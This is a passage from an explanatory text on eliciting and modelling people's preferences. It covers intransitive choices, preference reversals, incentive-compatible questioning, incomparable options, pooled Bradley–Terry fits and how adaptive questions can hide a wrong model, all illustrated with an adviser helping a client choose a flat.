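A choice between two trajectories can provide at most one bit of information. A demonstration with five possible actions at each step can provide up to 2.3 bits per step, or about 20 bits over the 8.8 steps of an average trajectory in the workshop experiments. Bajgar and colleagues accordingly write that comparisons generally give less information per query, but they recommend comparisons for tasks that people find difficult to demonstrate well.

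These are upper limits, and the actual gain depends on the question. The adviser gained 0.47 bits when the client acted out the week with a 50% chance of the canal flat. Suppose she instead asks him whether he prefers waiting and getting the canal flat or signing for the market flat, and he answers as reliably as he acts. He will probably choose the canal flat whether it is worth 4 or 8 to him, so she gains only 0.06 bits. If she has a record of a search that ended in a flat she knows is worth 6 to him, asking him to compare the canal flat with that one gives her 0.87 bits, more than the demonstration did.

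The effort a request takes matters as much as the information it provides. If the client needs ten minutes to act out a search and one minute to compare two searches, a comparison is the better use of his time whenever it provides more than a tenth of the information that acting one out would. The evidence on this is thin, because the gridworld, reward-design and pole-balancing experiments all used simulated answers, which take no effort.

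## When answers do not come from one stable ranking

Almost every method described so far assumes that the client has one ranking and that his answers depart from it only through random error. Most of the experiments simulated people for whom this was true. Real people sometimes answer in ways that don't fit this assumption, and psychologists and economists have argued for decades about how often this happens and why.

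### Preferences that go in a circle

Suppose a client chooses the cheaper of two flats unless the rents differ by 50 euros or less, in which case he chooses the quieter one. Flat A costs 900 euros and is very quiet, B costs 860 euros and is fairly quiet, and C costs 820 euros and is noisy. He chooses A over B and B over C because they are quieter, but C over A because it is 80 euros cheaper. No utility function can represent these choices.

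In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) designed an experiment to bring out this rule. He used five gambles, ranging from a 7/24 chance of winning 5 dollars to an 11/24 chance of winning 4 dollars. Neighbouring gambles differed by 25 cents in the prize and 1/24 in the probability of winning. Students saw the probabilities only as sectors of a disc, so small differences were easy to overlook. He screened 18 students and kept the eight who showed the expected pattern. Each of the eight then chose between every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions.

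One student chose the larger prize in 75% to 85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but chose the 5-dollar gamble over the 4-dollar one only 15% of the time. The majority choices of six of the eight students formed a cycle, and the violation of transitivity was significant for five under Tversky's test. In another experiment, 15 students, selected from 36, chose between college applicants. Cycles appeared in 31% of the triples, compared with the 20% Tversky expected from noisy but transitive choices.

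Tversky also proved that cycles can occur even when people take every difference into account. Suppose someone compares two options by judging how much the difference on each feature matters and adding up the results. With three or more features, their preferences are sure to be transitive only if the importance of a difference is proportional to its size. If a client thinks saving 100 euros matters more than twice as much as saving 50, his preferences among some possible set of flats will form a cycle.

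### One noisy ranking or several rankings

In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober dispute this evidence. Tversky's significance test used the wrong statistical distribution, and a 1985 reanalysis that corrected it left only one significant violation. They also argue that a cycle in someone's majority choices doesn't mean the person ever had cyclic preferences. In their example, a professor always picks the meeting place nearest to where she is teaching that day. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and ranks the meeting places ABC, BCA and CAB on those days. Overall, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, although her ranking is transitive every day.

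Even a person whose ranking changes from day to day can't produce every pattern of choices. If A is above B on 90% of days and B is above C on 90% of days, both must be true on at least 80% of days, so A must be above C at least that often. In general, any mixture of rankings satisfies

$$\Pr(A \succ B) + \Pr(B \succ C) - \Pr(A \succ C) \le 1.$$

For five options, these inequalities are enough to test whether some mixture of rankings could explain the choices. Regenwetter and colleagues found a significant violation for only one of Tversky's eight students. They then repeated his experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets, both from the same student, violated the inequalities significantly. In simulations, the test detected 77% of randomly generated violations, though it would probably miss more of the mild ones.

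This is good evidence that ordinary choices are mostly transitive at any one moment, but it doesn't support the assumption of a single stable ranking. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the professor's choices would give all three places the same utility and predict a 50% chance of her choosing either place in any pair. To predict her choices, the model would have to include the day of the week.

Noise in people's choices can also look like a systematic cycle. *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017) describes 100 identical people with noisy but transitive preferences who compare two bets and a sum of money. About 13 would produce a cycle in one direction and only about three in the other, because their choices about one bet are noisier. Counting cycles therefore isn't enough to show that preferences are intransitive. *Testing Transitivity*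 (2021) lists random error, changing preferences and differences between people as explanations that researchers have to separate from true intransitivity.

Some cycles seem to survive this scrutiny. Suppose three lotteries each pay one of three equally likely amounts: A pays 2, 4 or 9, B pays 1, 6 or 8, and C pays 3, 5 or 7. When each lottery is drawn separately, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. A person who prefers the lottery more likely to pay the larger amount will therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Butler and Pogrebna (2016), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries around this paradox and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after they considered noisy transitive explanations.

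### Choosing one bet but pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported another kind of inconsistency. They offered people a bet with a good chance of a modest prize and a bet with a poor chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, while few did the opposite. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

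The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate preference reversals by using real money and stricter controls, but the reversals persisted. Their experiments, reported in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), were "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". According to *Preference Reversals* (2010), the real-money incentives hardly changed the overall rate of reversals, and the original pattern doesn't fit the idea that people have stable preferences and make simple errors.

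Loomes and Pogrebna tested whether reversals come from cyclic preferences or from naming a price. Their safer bet gave a 70% chance of 15 pounds, and the riskier one a 30% chance of 40 pounds. They had 101 people choose between each bet and nine sums of money, four times each, and inferred a price for each bet from the choices. Only 10 of them chose one bet while valuing the other more. When Loomes and Pogrebna asked for prices directly, the usual strong pattern of reversals returned. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, also found fewer reversals with choice tasks than with pricing tasks.

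One explanation is that people construct a preference as they answer. Someone naming a price may start from the 40-pound prize and adjust too little for the low probability of winning it. When choosing between the bets, the same person may pay more attention to the chance of winning anything. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to both the type of question and random choice.

The strongest form of this view implies there is no ranking to recover. The evidence supports a weaker claim, since Loomes and Pogrebna found people's responses quite regular within each kind of task. An adviser could therefore fit one utility function to a client's choices and another to his prices, and both might predict well. But if she combined both sets of answers in one posterior, it would describe neither his choices nor his prices. She would do better to ask questions that resemble the decision he will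 make.

### What payment can achieve

Payment can give people a reason to answer truthfully, even if it doesn't make their answers consistent. Suppose an experimenter asks someone to make several choices, then picks one question at random and gives the person what they chose in it. An untrue answer can only lead to a worse prize, so the person does best by answering truthfully. In *Constrained preference elicitation*, Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021) worked out what else an experimenter can learn this way. They require truth to be strictly better than any lie, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

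Asking for less information can make it impossible to guarantee truthful answers through rewards. An experimenter can learn someone's favourite of A, B and C by letting them pick one and keep it. But no reward guarantees a truthful answer to the question "Is A your favourite, yes or no?" Suppose each answer earns a lottery over the three prizes. Someone with the ranking B, A, C should say no, so the lottery for "no" must give at least as high a chance of B, and no higher a chance of C, as the lottery for "yes". Someone with the ranking C, A, B should also say no, so the same must hold with B and C swapped. The two lotteries must then give the same chance of each prize, so nobody has a reason to prefer the true answer.

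If people trust the stated probabilities, the experimenter can also learn their least favourite option by giving them one of the other two with equal probability. If they suspect that the probabilities aren't exactly equal, they may have a reason to lie. Azrieli and colleagues prove that without this trust, the experimenter can learn only what people would choose from some fixed list of menus.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers gives people a new reason to lie, because a false answer can lead to a better question. Suppose a client values the canal flat at 1, the market flat at 0.3 and the station flat at 0.2. His adviser will ask him two questions and give him the flat he chose in one of them, picked at random. She first asks him to choose between the market and station flats. He knows that if he says "station", she will next offer the canal flat against the station flat, and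 that if he says "market", she will offer the market flat against a basement he likes less. If he is truthful, he gets the market flat, worth 0.3. If he lies in his first answer, he has an even chance of the canal or station flat, worth 0.6 on average. The adviser can prevent this by drawing the question that counts from a full list beforehand, keeping it secret, and asking it at the end if it hasn't come up.

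### Options that a client can't compare

A truthful client may have no preference to report. If the adviser insists on an answer, he might choose the canal flat half the time and the market flat the other half, and a Bradley–Terry model would treat them as tied. She can test whether they are tied by cutting the market flat's rent by 100 euros and asking again. If they are tied and he cares about 100 euros, he should choose the market flat clearly more often. If his choices don't change, he probably can't compare the two flats.

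Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say they are indifferent instead of forcing a choice. To represent answers such as "I can't compare them", the adviser needs a partial order. She can then rule out any flat he likes less than another available one, but several may remain, and he makes the final choice among them.

In *Information efficient learning of complexly structured preferences*, Jansen and colleagues (2021) describe a person's preferences with two relations, one for the order of the options and one for the strength of preference between them. They learn the order by asking simple ranking questions, and the strength by either measuring how long the person takes to answer or asking for a rough label. They give conditions under which each method recovers the true relations, and show that the best decision is sometimes clear before the relations are complete.

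The earlier choice between signing for the market flat and applying for the canal flat shows how this can work. The application had a 60% chance of success, and failure meant taking the station flat. Suppose the client can't name an indifference point but says moving from the market flat to the canal flat would matter more to him than moving from the station flat to the market flat. With the station flat at 0 and the canal flat at 1, the market flat must be worth less than 0.5. The application is worth 0.6, so he should apply, and the adviser doesn't need to ask anything else. Response times would be riskier evidence, because he may answer slowly when he is tired or the description is long.

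### How the answering interface affects the answers

The format of a question also affects how often people are willing to state a preference. Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, compared six formats in a study they had written up in 2022. Online participants guided a program that adjusted either the colours of a photo or a summary of a news article. In each round, the program proposed one or more versions and used the person's judgement to choose the next proposals. The analysis covered 360 people, 30 for each combination of format and task.

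People who rated one version at a time needed more rounds than those who compared pairs or rated several versions together. Judging a list took longer per round than judging a pair, but no longer per item. All formats had an "I don't know" option. In the text task, people used it more often when they had to rank a list without ties than when ties were allowed, so some probably used it to report indifference.

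Ou and colleagues recommend a format in which people rank a list and can also show how far apart the items are. For photos, this format led to higher ratings and higher estimated utility than the others. They draw the same conclusion for text, but their figures don't support it, since estimated utility was higher when people compared pairs. The program used different optimisation methods for ratings, pairs and rankings, which may explain some of the differences. Comparisons between the three ranking formats are more reliable because those formats shared one method.

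### One ranking fitted to many people

Pooling answers from people with different rankings raises a problem similar to the professor's changing rankings. Suppose 60% of clients rank the flats canal, market, station, and 40% rank them market, station, canal. None of them makes mistakes when answering. The adviser asks about each pair equally often and fits one Bradley–Terry model to all the answers.

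| Comparison | Share who choose the first flat | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Canal or market | 60% | 42% |
| Market or station | 100% | 82% |
| Canal or station | 60% | 78% |

The model ranks the market flat first, although 60% of clients prefer the canal flat to it. When each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their total wins, and the market flat wins every comparison with the station flat. The market flat may be a reasonable compromise, since no client ranks it last.

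The fitted ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. If 60% of the questions compare the canal and market flats and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs, the model ranks the canal flat first and gives it a 53% chance of being chosen over the market flat. If the response model were right, the mix of questions would affect only the precision of the estimates, but here it changes the ranking even with unlimited data.

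*Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (Fukuda and Inoue, 2026) estimates a group's preferences directly, as the share of people who would choose each product from the full range. To make answering easier, the method shows people a shorter list and assumes that the products on it keep the same relative shares, as in the first pick of a Plackett–Luce model with one set of utilities for the whole group. In the flat example, the true shares are 60% for the canal flat, 40% for the market flat and zero for the station flat. The model therefore predicts that everyone would choose the canal flat over the station flat, but 40% would not. An adviser could avoid this error by showing everyone the full list, but the questions would then be harder to answer. She could also fit a separate model for each group of similar clients, which takes more answers and some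 way of telling the groups apart.

### How adaptive questions can hide an error

Adaptive questioning can make a wrong model harder to detect, because the questioner uses that same model to choose the questions. Suppose three flats have the same rent but measure 40, 80 and 120 square metres. The client's ideal size is 90 square metres, and his utility falls with the square of the distance from it. The adviser assumes that he either always prefers more space or always prefers less. She thinks the two are equally likely and that each 10 square metres changes his utility by 0.5 units.

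| Comparison | If he always prefers more space | His actual preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or 40 square metres | 98% choose 120 | 98% choose 120 |
| 120 or 80 square metres | 88% choose 120 | 12% choose 120 |

Under her model, the question about 120 and 40 square metres has an expected information gain of 0.87 bits, compared with 0.47 for the one about 120 and 80. She asks the first, and he almost certainly picks 120. Repeating that question now has an expected gain of 0.09 bits, while the one about 120 and 80, which would expose her mistake, has only 0.04. If he picks 120 again, she will be nearly certain that he always prefers more space. She will then turn to other features and eventually recommend the largest flat. His answers all fit her model only because she never asked a question that could have contradicted it.

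Adaptive questions can also lose their advantage when the model of how people respond is incomplete. In Fukuda and Inoue's simulation, people were less likely to answer questions with long lists. Choosing questions by expected information gain favoured long lists, because an answer to one reveals more. After 100 rounds with seven products, this method had a squared error of 0.0152, compared with 0.0130 for random questions. Multiplying the expected gain by the estimated probability of getting an answer reduced the error to 0.0119. Fukuda and Inoue don't report how much these errors varied between runs, so the exact differences may not be reliable.

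### Ways to catch a wrong model

The simplest safeguard is to choose some questions at random. If the adviser makes a fifth of her questions random, the others still provide at least 80% of the information that the optimal design would, so the variance of her estimates rises by at most 25%. Five random questions about the three sizes would have an 87% chance of including the revealing pair. One unexpected answer could be a slip, so she would want to repeat the question. If he always prefers more space, the chance that he picks 80 over 120 three times in a row is only 0.2%.

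Repeating questions also shows whether his answers are as reliable as the model assumes. But repeating the question about 120 and 40 square metres would never reveal the mistake, because his answers would stay the same. Repetition also takes many questions. In the study by Regenwetter and colleagues, each student made 818 choices to test transitivity for three sets of five gambles, compared with the 25 questions the automated property adviser asked.

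The adviser can also set some answers aside and check how well the fitted model predicts them. In the pooled example, this would show her that 60% of clients choose the canal flat over the market flat, while the model predicts 42%. The answers she sets aside should come from randomly chosen questions, since a model can predict answers well on the questions it was used to select and still be wrong elsewhere. She also can't use these answers in the estimates until the check is over.

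A more robust criterion scores questions under several response models at once. Suppose the adviser is now almost sure that the client prefers more space, but gives a 10% probability to the ideal-size model. Both models predict the same answer for 120 and 40 square metres, so that question can't help her choose between them. They predict different answers for 120 and 80, so the expected gain for that question rises to 0.19 bits and she asks it. The extra calculation is small here but grows with the number of models, and she has to use some questions to choose between models instead of refining the estimates. The criterion also protects her only against errors she has thought to include, so she still needs some random questions to find the others.
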